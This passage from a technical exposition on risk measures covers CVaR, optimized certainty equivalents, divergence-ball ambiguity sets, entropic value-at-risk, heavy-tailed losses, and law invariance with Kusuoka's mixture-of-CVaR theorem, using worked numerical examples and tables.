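| 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 | – | 6.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.1875, 0.0625 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 13.6 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0, 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 1 | 32.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 10 | 55 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 100 | 100 |

At α = 1 no probability can rise, so none can fall, and CVaR is the mean. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the largest possible loss. With finitely many outcomes, CVaR equals the largest loss once α is no larger than the probability of the worst outcome. With 20 equally likely scenarios, this happens at α = 0.05. If the loss has no upper limit, CVaR keeps growing as α shrinks. For a normally distributed loss, it lies 2.06 standard deviations above the mean at α = 0.05, 2.67 at 0.01 and 3.37 at 0.001.

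At the top of the table, for α of 0.5 or more, CVaR is 6.8/α, the mean loss divided by α. This formula holds whenever the loss is never negative and the chance of any loss is at most α, a fact that *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses in one of its proofs. Among decisions that meet these conditions, CVaR therefore gives the same ranking as the mean and adds no aversion to large losses. At α = 0.05, a 3% chance of losing 100 has a CVaR of 60, while a 1% chance of losing 299 has a CVaR of 59.8 and counts as slightly safer.

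### Minimising CVaR without an adversary

A robust decision-maker has to minimise over decisions x while an adversary maximises over distributions. Duality replaces the adversary's maximum with a minimum over w, so the whole problem becomes one minimisation over x and w together. With finitely many scenarios, it is enough to add one variable u_i per scenario:

minimise w + Σ (p_i / α) u_i over x, w and u, subject to u_i ≥ X_i(x) − w and u_i ≥ 0,

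where X_i(x) is the loss from decision x in scenario i. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that the problem is convex if the loss is convex in x and the set of decisions is convex. If the losses and constraints are linear, it is a linear programme.

Take the farm from the previous section, where a wet season has probability 0.2. If a share s of the land grows crop A and the rest crop B, the loss is 10 + 40s in a wet season and 30 − 20s in a dry one. At α = 0.5 the solution is again s = 1/3, with w = 23.3 and both u_i equal to zero. A solver also returns a multiplier for each constraint u_i ≥ X_i(x) − w, and these multipliers are the adversary's probabilities. Here they are 1/3 for wet and 2/3 for dry, the distribution under which the robust planting was optimal in the previous section.

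### Reading 1/α as a budget

A cap of 10 allows any event to be up to ten times as likely as modelled. More exactly, the adversary can raise the probability of an event A to P(A)/α or to 1, whichever is smaller. At α = 0.1, an event with a modelled probability of 0.1% can reach 1%, one of 2% can reach 20%, and anything at 10% or above can become certain. Because the cap is a multiple, it allows only a small absolute increase for rare events. If the model puts a disaster at 0.01% and its true chance is 1%, the set contains the true distribution only if α is 0.01 or less.

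A suspected distribution is in the CVaR set if its likelihood ratio to P never exceeds the cap of 1/α. The records in the opening section allowed a probability of up to 10% for the loss of 100, against 5% under P, so the largest ratio is 2, which is within the cap at α = 0.5. Some papers state the cap as a distance. *DORO* (2021), for example, describes the CVaR set as a ball around P of radius −log α, which is the logarithm of the largest permitted ratio, or 2.3 at α = 0.1.

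Errors in several independent parts of a model multiply. Suppose that each of the two machines really breaks down with probability 9%, not 3%. The chance that both fail is then 0.81% instead of 0.09%, so the true distribution lies in the set only if the cap is at least 9. With ten machines the cap would have to be 3 to the power 10, or 59,049. (In a multi-step problem the ratios multiply along a trajectory in the same way.)

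A distribution outside the set can still have an expected loss below the CVaR. For example, tripling all ten breakdown probabilities raises the expected cost from 30 to 90, while the CVaR with a cap of only 4 is about 115. The CVaR bounds the expected value of every possible loss under any distribution in the set, but for a distribution outside it, the bound has to be checked for each particular loss.

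### Deleting events at no charge

The cap limits how far a probability can rise, but a probability can fall to zero. At α = 0.1 the adversary can remove any event with a modelled probability of up to 90%. In the four-outcome example it removes the losses of 0 and 1, which together had a probability of 80%. Removing an event frees probability for the adversary to move to the worst outcomes and does not count against the cap.

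Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, work with an equivalent description. If Q never exceeds P/α, then whatever is left of P after taking out α times Q is non-negative, so

P = αQ + (1 − α)R

for some distribution R. Q is then a subpopulation that makes up a share α of P, and R is everybody else. Removing R costs nothing because Q describes only the people in the subpopulation. CVaR is the mean loss of the worst-off subpopulation of that size, so it is an upper bound on the mean loss of every group that makes up at least α of the population, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to which group.

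This adversary can also select people for their bad luck. Suppose a treatment fails at random for half of the patients in every clinic, and a failure counts as a loss of 1. At α = 0.5 the CVaR is 1, because the adversary keeps only the patients for whom the treatment failed, even though the mean loss in every clinic is 0.5. Duchi and colleagues regard this as too conservative for many prediction tasks. They let the adversary reweight only the inputs, such as the clinic, and keep the probability of each result given the input fixed. The worst case is then the CVaR of the mean loss given the input, which is 0.5 here.

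Another remedy is a floor. Suppose that every likelihood ratio must lie between a and b, with 0 ≤ a < 1 < b. The adversary has to keep a share a of P unchanged and can reweight only the rest, so the worst expected loss is

a · E_P[X] + (1 − a) · CVaR at tail fraction (1 − a)/(b − a).

With b = 10 and a = 0.5, every outcome must remain at least half as likely as modelled, and the worst-case expected loss in the four-outcome example falls from 55 to 51.15. Ang and colleagues describe the same set, but their printed formula omits the factor 1 − a and uses a different tail fraction. At a = 0.5, their formula would give a risk of 1.5 for a certain loss of 1.

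### How value-at-risk differs from CVaR

VaR uses the same P and α, but it is not subadditive, so no set of distributions has VaR as its worst expected loss.

VaR also does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. If the largest loss in the four-outcome example were 10,000 instead of 100, VaR at α = 0.1 would still be 10, while CVaR would rise from 55 to 5,005. A firm that only has to keep its VaR below a limit can meet the requirement however large its losses are in the worst 5% of cases.

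Small changes in α can make VaR jump. In the example, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.049 raises VaR from 10 to 100 but leaves CVaR at 100. Rockafellar and Uryasev explain this through the minimisation formula, in which CVaR is the minimum value and VaR is a point where it occurs. When a curve is nearly flat at the bottom, a slight tilt can move its lowest point a long way while hardly changing its lowest height.

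The choice between VaR and CVaR matters much less when losses are normally distributed, because each is then the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that if α is at most 0.5 and the required expected return is a binding constraint, the portfolio with the smallest VaR also has the smallest CVaR and variance.

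## Choosing a divergence penalty through optimized certainty equivalents

The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula for CVaR adds a sure amount w to a penalty of 1/α for each unit of loss beyond w. Other convex penalties on losses give other risk measures, known as optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs), each with its own adversary. Under CVaR, the adversary can use any likelihood ratio up to 1/α without a divergence penalty, but none above it. Most other OCEs allow any ratio, with a divergence penalty that rises as the ratio moves away from 1.

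Let φ(s) be the price of a likelihood ratio of s. The function φ is convex and never negative, equals 0 at s = 1, and is infinite for negative s. With L for the likelihood ratio dQ/dP, the average price under P is the φ-divergence of Q from P:

D(Q, P) = E_P[φ(L)].

The convex conjugate of φ, written φ*(t), is the largest value of st − φ(s) over all s. When an adversary multiplies the probability of a loss t by s, each unit of the original probability contributes st to the expected loss and φ(s) to the penalty, so φ*(t) is the largest loss, net of the penalty, that the adversary can obtain from that outcome.

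### A sure part and a remainder

The OCE of a loss X is

ρ(X) = the smallest value, over all numbers w, of w + E_P[φ*(X − w)].

Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, showed that a criterion they first published in 1986 produces convex risk measures. In the version for losses that Kuhn and colleagues describe, the decision-maker can take a sure part w of the loss now and leave the remainder X − w for later. The sure part costs w, and φ* determines the charge for the remainder. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give the same interpretation for income, where a person consumes part of an uncertain future income today and chooses the amount that maximizes present value.

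The conditions on φ imply that φ*(0) = 0 and that φ*(t) is at least t. A positive remainder therefore adds at least its own size to the total, while a negative remainder, which occurs when w is too large, subtracts at most its own size. No split can bring the total below E_P[X], and for a sure loss of c the minimum total is exactly c, attained at w = c.

An OCE is translation-invariant because adding c to the loss adds c to the best w. It is monotone because φ* never decreases. *Multivariate Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Measures and their Numerical Computation* (2022) shows convexity by averaging the splits. If w is the best split for X and v is the best for Y, the average of w and v is a permitted split for the average of X and Y, and a convex charge on an average is at most the average of the charges.

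Raising w by a small amount adds that amount to the total, but lowers the average of φ* at the remainder by about that amount times the average slope. These two effects balance at the best w, so the slopes average 1 under P. Since the slopes are also non-negative, they are likelihood ratios, and they are the ones the adversary chooses.

### The adversary behind the split

For any distribution Q with likelihood ratio L, and any w,

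E_Q[X] = w + E_P[L · (X − w)] ≤ w + E_P[φ*(X − w)] + E_P[φ(L)].

The inequality holds outcome by outcome, because φ*(t) is at least st − φ(s) for every s. Moving the last term to the left shows that E_Q[X] − D(Q, P) never exceeds the expression that defines the OCE. The two are equal when w is the best split and L is the slope of φ* at each remainder. The OCE is therefore a worst case with a penalty:

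ρ(X) = the largest value of E_Q[X] − D(Q, P) over all Q.

Where φ* has a kink, L can take any value between the slopes on either side. In the CVaR calculation at α = 0.1, the loss of 10 is at the kink, and its likelihood ratio of 3.33 is between the slopes 0 and 10.

| Risk measure | φ(s) | φ*(t) | Adversary's likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at α | 0 for s from 0 to 1/α, otherwise infinite | max(t, 0)/α | 1/α above VaR, 0 below it |
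| Entropic, (1/β) log E_P[exp(βX)] | (s log s − s + 1)/β | (exp(βt) − 1)/β | proportional to exp(βX) |
| Mean plus β times the variance | (s − 1)²/(4β), even for negative s | t + βt² | 1 + 2β(X − E_P[X]) |
| Mean plus β times the average distance from the median, β ≤ 1 | 0 for s from 1 − β to 1 + β, otherwise infinite | (1 + β)t for t ≥ 0, (1 − β)t for t < 0 | 1 + β above the median, 1 − β below it |

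In the entropic case, the average of φ(L) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence divided by β, so

(1/β) log E_P[exp(βX)] = the largest value of E_Q[X] − KL(Q, P)/β over all Q.

A larger β reduces the penalty on the adversary's changes. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero shows that the best sure part is the entropic risk. The last row of the table is the remedy from the previous section that bounds the likelihood ratio from below as well as above.

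Kuhn and colleagues state the penalty identity for a φ that curves upwards at s = 1, which excludes CVaR because its φ is flat there. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give a version without that condition, but their paper prints the two cases of the CVaR utility function in the wrong order. Some papers define φ for the KL divergence as s log s, without the terms −s + 1. Those terms average to zero, so the risk is the same, but φ* and the best w change.

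### Where mean-variance breaks the rules

The mean-variance row has a different φ from the others because its adversary may use negative likelihood ratios. The free lottery ticket from the section on coherent measures wins 10 with probability 0.1, so as a loss it has mean −1 and variance 9. With β = 0.2, its mean-variance risk is −1 + 0.2 × 9 = 0.8, so the ticket counts as worse than nothing. The adversary assigns a "probability" of −0.26 to winning.

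If φ is infinite for negative s, the penalty is the ordinary chi-square divergence (the P-average of (L − 1)²) divided by 4β. The adversary can then lower the probability of winning no further than zero, and the risk is −0.14. The ticket is again an improvement, as monotonicity requires.

The two versions agree when no loss lies more than 1/(2β) below the mean, because then no ratio is negative. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz impose the corresponding limit on incomes when they treat mean-variance as an OCE. For the ticket, whose best outcome is 9 below the mean loss, the limit is β = 1/18. Beyond such a limit, the variance formula is no longer a worst case over genuine probability distributions.

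### A price for distance, or a fixed budget

Instead of charging for divergence, a decision-maker can forbid any Q whose divergence from P exceeds a radius r. The result is a ball around P:

ball form: the largest value of E_Q[X] over all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r.

The ball is a fixed convex set, so this risk measure is coherent for any φ. The penalty form is always convex, but it is coherent only if φ takes only the values 0 and infinity, as it does for CVaR. *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence* (2020) explains that φ determines the shape of the ball and a second parameter determines its radius, which analysts often set based on the amount of data.

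The ball form has a dual with one extra multiplier, λ:

the smallest value, over all w and all λ > 0, of w + λr + λE_P[φ*((X − w)/λ)].

Scaling the penalty function φ by λ shows why. The conjugate of λφ is λφ*(t/λ), so the terms without λr are the OCE for the scaled function. This OCE is at least E_Q[X] − λD(Q, P) for every Q. If Q is in the ball, D(Q, P) is at most r, so adding λr makes the whole expression at least E_Q[X]. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the smallest such bound equals the worst case if r is positive, φ is continuous at 1 and Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P.

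The multiplier λ measures how fast the worst expected loss rises with the radius. Since the dual is a minimisation, a decision-maker can minimise over w, λ and the decision x together. The best decision for the ball also minimises the penalty form at the resulting λ, but a different decision problem with the same ball generally has a different λ.

### Entropic value-at-risk

The entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced, is the ball form with KL divergence and radius log(1/α). Minimising the dual over w and writing t for 1/λ leaves a problem in one variable:

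EVaR = the smallest value, over all t > 0, of (log E_P[exp(tX)] + log(1/α)) / t.

*Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives both forms and notes that a change of variable makes the minimisation convex. The worst distribution is an "exponential tilt", which multiplies each probability by exp(tX) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

EVaR is never smaller than CVaR at the same α, because its KL ball contains every distribution that CVaR allows. KL divergence is the average of log L under Q, so if L never exceeds 1/α, the divergence is at most log(1/α), which is the radius of the ball. No smaller KL ball contains all of these distributions if some event A has probability exactly α, because conditioning P on A gives L = 1/α throughout A and a KL divergence of log(1/α).

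A chi-square ball of radius 1/α − 1 lies between the two sets. The chi-square divergence is the average of L under Q, minus 1, so the cap keeps it within this radius. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so every Q in the chi-square ball is also in the KL ball. For the loss of 0, 1, 10 or 100 at α = 0.1, the three sets give:

| Constraint | Worst probabilities of 0, 1, 10, 100 | Worst expected loss |
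|---|---|---|
| likelihood ratio at most 10 (CVaR) | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 55 |
| chi-square at most 9 | 0.029, 0.059, 0.216, 0.695 | 71.8 |
| KL at most 2.30 (EVaR) | 0.054, 0.034, 0.027, 0.885 | 88.8 |

The chi-square figure is the mean plus √9 = 3 standard deviations, or 6.8 + 3 × 21.66. The same formula holds for any radius r, with √r in place of 3, as long as no likelihood ratio becomes negative.

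For EVaR the best t is 0.051. The adversary makes the loss of 100 about 17.7 times as likely as under P, well above CVaR's cap, but still gives the outcome without a loss a probability of more than 5%. Since λ is 1/0.051, or 19.6, adding 0.1 to the radius raises the worst expected loss by about 1.9. The entropic risk measure with β = 0.051 has the same worst distribution, but its value is only 43.7 because it subtracts the penalty. The value of the penalty form is therefore not an upper bound on the expected loss under its own worst distribution.

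EVaR is also a convenient upper bound when CVaR is hard to compute. When X is a sum of independent losses, log E_P[exp(tX)] is the sum of the same quantity for each loss, so computing EVaR doesn't require the distribution of the total. *Entropic Risk-Averse Generalized Momentum Methods*, a 2022 paper on optimization algorithms that use noisy gradients, bounds CVaR by controlling EVaR.

### The price of making a rare event common

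Suppose that the adversary raises the probability of an event to 10% and scales down the rest of P in proportion. The cost depends on how rare the event was and on the divergence:

| Probability under P | Likelihood ratio | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | 1.06 | 10,000 |

For a rare event with probability p under P and q under Q, the ratio is q/p, the chi-square divergence is roughly q²/p, and the KL divergence grows only like q log(1/p). At α = 0.1, CVaR allows only the change in the first row. The chi-square ball of radius 9 does the same, though the change in the second row is only just outside it. The KL ball of radius 2.30 allows all three. KL therefore suits someone who doubts the model's estimates of very small probabilities, while a ratio cap suits someone who trusts them to within a known factor.

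The contrast is even greater when a model has many independent parts. For the ten machines of the previous section, which each break down with probability 9% rather than the modelled 3%, the ratio cap had to be 59,049, and CVaR at that level is about 433. KL divergences of independent parts add up, and each machine contributes 0.041, so a radius of 0.41 is enough. The worst expected cost in that ball is 90, which equals the true expected cost. The ratio cap has to cover the case in which all ten machines fail, however improbable, whereas KL averages log L under Q.

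This additivity helps explain the use of KL penalties in Markov decision processes, where errors accumulate over many steps. A ball also lets the adversary concentrate all the allowed divergence on one part. With a radius of 0.41, the adversary could leave the breakdown probabilities of nine machines unchanged and raise that of the tenth from 3% to about 28%.

### Heavy-tailed losses

KL divergence penalizes raising the probability of rare events only lightly, which becomes a problem when losses have no upper limit. Suppose the probability of a loss above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, a power law with a mean of 1.5. If an adversary raises the probability of a loss above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.001, the KL divergence is only 0.034, but the expected loss increases by about 1,500. If the adversary instead raises the probability of a loss above 10¹² from 10⁻³⁶ to 10⁻⁶, the divergence falls to 0.00007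 and the increase is about 1.5 million. By moving to still larger losses, the adversary can make the divergence as small and the increase as large as desired. The KL worst case is therefore infinite for every positive radius, while CVaR at α = 0.1 is 3.2.

Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) show in *What's in a ball?* that this happens for any reference model whose tail is heavier than exponential, including the lognormal distribution that finance and insurance often use. Reducing the radius does not help, because a KL ball of any positive radius contains distributions with an infinite mean.

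| Loss under P | KL ball | Chi-square ball | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal or exponential | finite | finite | finite |
| lognormal | infinite | finite | finite |
| power law with finite variance | infinite | finite | finite |
| power law with finite mean, infinite variance | infinite | infinite | finite |

The penalty form needs more care than the ball when the loss is exponentially distributed, because the entropic risk it gives is infinite once β reaches 1 divided by the mean. EVaR, which corresponds to the ball, is finite at every α because the minimisation over t can use a smaller value.

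Estimating EVaR from a sample may hide the problem, because the estimate can't exceed the largest loss in the sample and so is always finite. If the true loss is lognormal, the estimate grows without limit as the sample gets larger.

A finite answer does not prove that a penalty is cautious enough, though. CVaR stays finite because its adversary can only multiply the tail of P by a constant, which cannot produce a heavier type of tail. Kruse and colleagues find a similar limit for chi-square and related divergences. Divergence balls around a normal model contain normal tails with a somewhat larger variance, but no exponential or power-law tails. If the model is a power law, the balls do include heavier power laws, and for the loss above, chi-square allows tail probabilities that fall almost as slowly as 1/x^1.5. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*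 (2025) objects that including these heavier tails inflates estimates of extreme risk at any fixed radius.

For lognormal and similar models, KL thus allows too many alternative distributions and chi-square too few. Kruse and colleagues construct penalties in between, which grow faster than the KL penalty but more slowly than s^p for any p > 1. The user chooses the heaviest power-law tail to consider, and the worst case remains finite. Kruse and colleagues apply the method to a model of solar-flare severity, which matters for spacecraft design. The KL worst case for that model is infinite.

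### Events that P rules out

With a KL or chi-square ball, the adversary still faces the limit on reweighting from the opening section and cannot use an outcome with probability zero under P. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* calls this EVaR's "blind spot". It arises because φ(s)/s grows without bound as s increases, so moving any probability to such an outcome would make the divergence infinite.

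Some divergences have a φ that grows only in proportion to s, so they can give a finite distance to a distribution that puts probability outside the support of P. The simplest is total variation, with φ(s) = |s − 1|/2, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any event. In the four-outcome example, a total-variation ball of radius 0.01 lets the adversary move 1% of the probability from the outcome 0 to the worst outcome, which raises the expected loss from 6.8 to 7.8. If the analyst adds a loss of 1,000 to the list of possible outcomes, the adversary can move the 1% there instead, and the worst-case expected loss is 16.8.

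Many papers require absolute continuity even for total variation, which restores the limit of 7.8. Kuhn and colleagues treat balls with and without this restriction separately because their duals differ. Without it, the dual has an additional constraint involving the largest loss among all listed outcomes, including those with probability zero under P. The analyst must then decide which outcomes to list. If they include arbitrarily large losses, the worst case is infinite for any positive radius.

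## Checking whether an ambiguity set depends only on the loss distribution

Every risk measure in the previous section depends only on the distribution of the loss under P, so two losses with the same distribution have the same risk, whichever events produce them. A risk measure with this property is called law-invariant. Law invariance lets an analyst estimate risk from a list of past losses without knowing what caused each one. However, a law-invariant measure cannot reflect more doubt about one cause than about another.

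One likelihood ratio is a rearrangement of another if both have the same distribution under P. On a space without atoms, a coherent measure with the Fatou property is law-invariant exactly when its ambiguity set contains every rearrangement of every ratio in it. Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024) start from this known result in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*. The CVaR set meets the condition because rearranging a ratio does not change its largest value. Divergence balls meet it because rearranging does not change the average of φ(L).

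A set fails the check if two losses have the same distribution under P but different worst cases over the set. In the opening section, the probability of the loss of 100 could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, with the probability of the outcome 0 adjusted to compensate. Suppose one bet loses 1 when the outcome is 0, and another loses 1 when it is anything else. Under P each bet loses with probability 0.5, but the highest probability of losing over the set is 0.53 for the first and 0.55 for the second. Sets based on known moments or on Wasserstein distance, which the next section covers, can fail in the same way.

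### A theorem about mixtures of CVaR

Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that on a space without atoms every law-invariant coherent measure with the Fatou property has the form

ρ(X) = the largest value, over all weightings m in some set M, of the m-weighted average of the CVaRs of X.

A weighting spreads a total weight of 1 over the tail fractions α from 0 to 1, where CVaR is the mean at α = 1 and the largest loss at α = 0. Any maximum of such weighted averages of CVaR is law-invariant and coherent, because CVaR is, and averages and maxima preserve both properties. A probability space has no atoms if, for instance, it includes a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

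The idea of the proof is easiest to see with n equally likely outcomes.

1. The set is closed under rearrangement. Let L be a likelihood ratio in the set, and let L′ have the same values in a different order. For any loss X, the average of L′ · X equals the average of L · X′, where X′ is X with its values moved the opposite way. That average is at most ρ(X′), which equals ρ(X) by law invariance. So L′ satisfies every inequality that defines the set.
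2. The worst rearrangement pairs large ratios with large losses. Suppose that one outcome has a larger loss than another but a smaller ratio. Swapping the two ratios raises the expected loss by the difference in losses times the difference in ratios, divided by n. The adversary gains from such swaps until the ratios and the losses are in the same order.
3. A ratio that increases with the loss is a mixture of CVaR ratios. Take four outcomes, from the smallest loss to the largest, with ratios 0.4, 0.4, 1.2 and 2. This staircase consists of a height of 0.4 on all four outcomes, a further 0.8 on the worst half and a further 0.8 on the worst quarter. The CVaR ratio at α is a single step of height 1/α on the worst α share, so each step has a weight equal to its height times its width. The weights are 0.4 on the mean, 0.4 on CVaR at α = 0.5 and 0.2 on CVaR at α = 0.25. They add up to 1 because the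 ratio averages 1.

Each ratio in the set therefore gives one weighting, and the worst case over the set is the largest of the weighted averages. Kusuoka extends this to general losses by dividing the unit interval into smaller and smaller equal pieces and using the Fatou property to pass to the limit.

### Measures with a single weighting

When M contains only one weighting, ρ is a spectral measure, such as half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1. For the loss of 0, 1, 10 or 100, this gives 0.5 × 6.8 + 0.5 × 55 = 30.9.

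The ambiguity set of this measure is a case of the ratio bounds with a floor from the section on CVaR. It contains every distribution whose likelihood ratio stays between 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. The worst distribution gives the four outcomes probabilities of 0.25, 0.15, 0.325 and 0.275. The two bounds limit the probability of any event:

| Probability under P | Highest probability, half mean and half CVaR | Highest probability, CVaR at α = 0.1 |
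|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 100% |
| 40% | 70% | 100% |

For a spectral measure, these limits on single events determine the whole set, which is not true of coherent measures in general. We can also recover the weighting from them. The CVaR of a loss of 1 with probability c is the smaller of c/α and 1. As c grows, the measured risk in the example rises at a rate of 5.5 until c reaches 0.1, and at a rate of 0.5 after that. The rate changes at the CVaR's level, 0.1, and the size of the drop, 5, multiplied by that level gives the CVaR's weight, 0.5. Kusuoka uses this calculation to prove that no two weightings give the same spectral measure.

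Spectral measures assign no diversification benefit to losses that rise and fall together. Two losses are comonotone if neither ever falls when the other rises, like the flood damage to two houses on the same river. Kusuoka shows that a law-invariant coherent measure with the Fatou property is spectral exactly when ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) for all comonotone losses. A spectral measure is additive for comonotone losses because they have the same order, so one likelihood ratio is worst for both. Conversely, if ρ is additive for comonotone losses, the worst likelihood ratio for X + Y is also worst for X and for Y. The same holds for any finite number of losses arranged in increasing order, and a compactness argument then gives one likelihood ratio that is worst for all such losses.

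### Measures that need many weightings

The farm's rule from the section on coherent measures, the expected loss plus the average excess over it, is law-invariant but not spectral. Its value is the largest, over all α, of

(1 − α) · E_P[X] + α · CVaR at α.

The best α is the probability that the loss exceeds its mean. For crop A, which does badly in the wet season, α is 0.2 and the formula gives 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 50 = 24.4. For crop B, α is 0.8 and the result is 0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 30 = 29.2. Both match the earlier figures. The change of weighting breaks comonotone additivity. Under this rule, the four-outcome loss has a risk of 11.94, and a loss of 100 in each of its last three outcomes has a risk of 75. Additivity would require their sum to have a risk of 86.94, but its risk is 85.2.

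The set M is not unique, since adding a weighting that never gives the largest value leaves the maximum unchanged. Pichler and Shapiro (2018), in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, prove that there is a unique smallest closed set. It consists of the weightings whose likelihood ratio is the only worst case for some loss, together with their limits. For a spectral measure, this set contains a single weighting. For the farm's rule, it must include every α between 0 and 1, because each α is the only one that gives the largest value for a loss of 1 with probability α. For the chi-square ball of the previous section, it consists of the weightings whose ratios lie on the boundary of the ball.

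A weighting can be redundant even when this isn't obvious. Shifting weight towards smaller tail fractions always makes a measure more cautious, but Pichler and Shapiro give two weightings that cannot be ranked this way. The first puts 10% of the weight on α = 0.8 and 90% on α = 0.4. The second puts 20% on α = 0.5 and 80% on α = 0.1. The first has more weight at or below 0.4, but the second has more at or below 0.1. The first is still redundant, because the second gives at least as high a risk for a loss of 1 at every probability.

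### Outcomes of unequal probability

The theorem can fail on a space with atoms. Suppose there are only two outcomes, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the rule's value is the loss in the second outcome. This is the worst case over a set with one member, the distribution that makes the second outcome certain, so the rule is coherent. It is also law-invariant, but only because the probabilities are unequal, so two different losses never have the same distribution. Now let the loss be 3 in the first outcome and 0 in the second. Its mean is 1, but the rule gives 0. Every CVaR is at least the mean, so no mixture of CVaRs can give 0 here. Pichler and Shapiro present a general version of this example, a variation on one by Georg Pflug and Werner Römisch.

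The rule has no law-invariant extension once outcome 2 is split into two halves, each with probability 1/3. A loss of 3 in either half has the same distribution as a loss of 3 in outcome 1, so a law-invariant extension would give each of these three losses a risk of 0. Their sum is a sure loss of 3, which by subadditivity would have a risk of at most 0, but a sure loss of 3 must have a risk of 3.

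Such rules are not *functionally coherent*. *Kusuoka Representations of Coherent Risk Measures in General Probability Spaces* introduced this term for measures that extend to a law-invariant coherent measure on a space without atoms. These are the measures with a CVaR mixture formula. A rule qualifies if its formula applies to every finite distribution and is coherent across all of them. The farm's rule meets both conditions.

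Uğurlu (2014), in *On the Coherent Risk Measure Representations in the Discrete Probability Spaces*, reports Johannes Leitner's equivalent criterion that the measure must respect second-order stochastic dominance. In particular, spreading out a loss without changing its mean must never lower its measured risk. The two-outcome rule violates this condition because replacing a sure loss of 1 with the loss of 3 or 0 lowers the measured risk from 1 to 0.

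Uğurlu also proves that when all outcomes are equally likely, every law-invariant coherent measure meets the criterion. An analyst who works with unweighted samples therefore doesn't need to check it, but one who assigns unequal probabilities to a few scenarios does. Even with equal probabilities, the weighting may not be unique. For example, on a fair coin toss, half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.5 always equals the CVaR at α = 2/3.

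### A fair die and an untested valve

Suppose one loss is 60 if a well-tested die shows a six and 0 otherwise. Another is 60 if a newly designed valve fails and 0 otherwise, and the engineers' best guess is that it fails with probability 1/6. The two losses have the same distribution under P, so every law-invariant risk measure assigns them the same value. CVaR at α = 0.5 is 20 for each, double the mean of 10. The adversary can raise the probability of either event to at most 1/3, even though nobody doubts the die and little is known about the valve.

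Economists call law invariance "probabilistic sophistication", and people often violate it when betting on Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. If P splits the 60 equally between black and yellow, red and black each have probability 1/3. A law-invariant measure then assigns the same value to a bet on red and a bet on black with the same payoff, but many people prefer to bet on red.

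If we keep only the distributions in the set that leave the die fair, the only law-invariant measure this can give on a space without atoms is the plain mean. When every distribution in the set gives a six probability 1/6, the loss Z on the die has ρ(Z) = 10 and ρ(−Z) = −10, which add up to 0. Each weighting in the mixture formula must then give CVaR(Z) + CVaR(−Z) an average of at most 0. Because Z is not constant, that sum is positive at every α below 1 and 0 at α = 1, so all the weight must be at α = 1. The set therefore contains only P.

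The literature calls this a collapse to the mean. Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues (2020), in *Law-invariant functionals that collapse to the mean*, prove it for convex measures and much wider classes of losses. They show that, up to scaling and an added constant, the mean is the only law-invariant convex rule that is linear along a single non-constant loss with non-zero mean. For rules that are linear throughout, *Do law-invariant linear functionals collapse to the mean?* (2021) gives the bounded case, which shows again why the two-outcome rule has no counterpart on a space without atoms. *A unifying perspective on the collapse to the mean for law-invariant functionals* (2026) collects the known conditions and warns that a designer may cause the collapse unintentionally.

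### Law invariance for some events only

Shen and colleagues respond with a weaker requirement, which they call partial law invariance. They choose a source, meaning a collection of events such as those determined by the die, and require losses with the same distribution to have the same risk only when the losses depend on that source alone. In one of their constructions, the adversary must leave the distribution of the trusted source as it is under P and cannot use a likelihood ratio above 1/α. The resulting risk measure equals the mean for losses that depend only on the trusted source and CVaR for losses independent of it. For all other losses, it lies between the two.

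With α = 0.5, the die now has a risk of 10 and the valve still has a risk of 20. If the two losses are added, the adversary leaves the die's probabilities unchanged and doubles the valve's chance of failure. The resulting risk is 30, whereas ordinary CVaR gives 40.

To test for law invariance, we now first average each likelihood ratio in the set over everything outside the source, so that it depends only on events in the source. The set of averaged ratios, together with its limits, must be closed under rearrangement. In the die example, every averaged ratio is 1, so the condition holds.

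A decision-maker can also be risk-averse about the trusted source. Shen and colleagues take the largest CVaR over all models in the set and find that it has a formula much like Rockafellar and Uryasev's:

the smallest value, over all w, of w + E_P[worst mean excess over w, given the trusted source] / α.

They apply it to two assets whose losses are normally distributed with the same mean, a standard deviation of 10% and a correlation of 0.5. The investor trusts only the first asset's distribution. At α = 0.05, an investor with no doubts splits the money equally. As doubt about the rest of the model grows, the best portfolio moves towards holding only the first asset, though more slowly if the second has a higher expected return. If the second asset's standard deviation is very small, the investor puts everything into it despite the doubt. The parameters are invented, so the example shows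 how the measure behaves but not whether it improves real portfolios.

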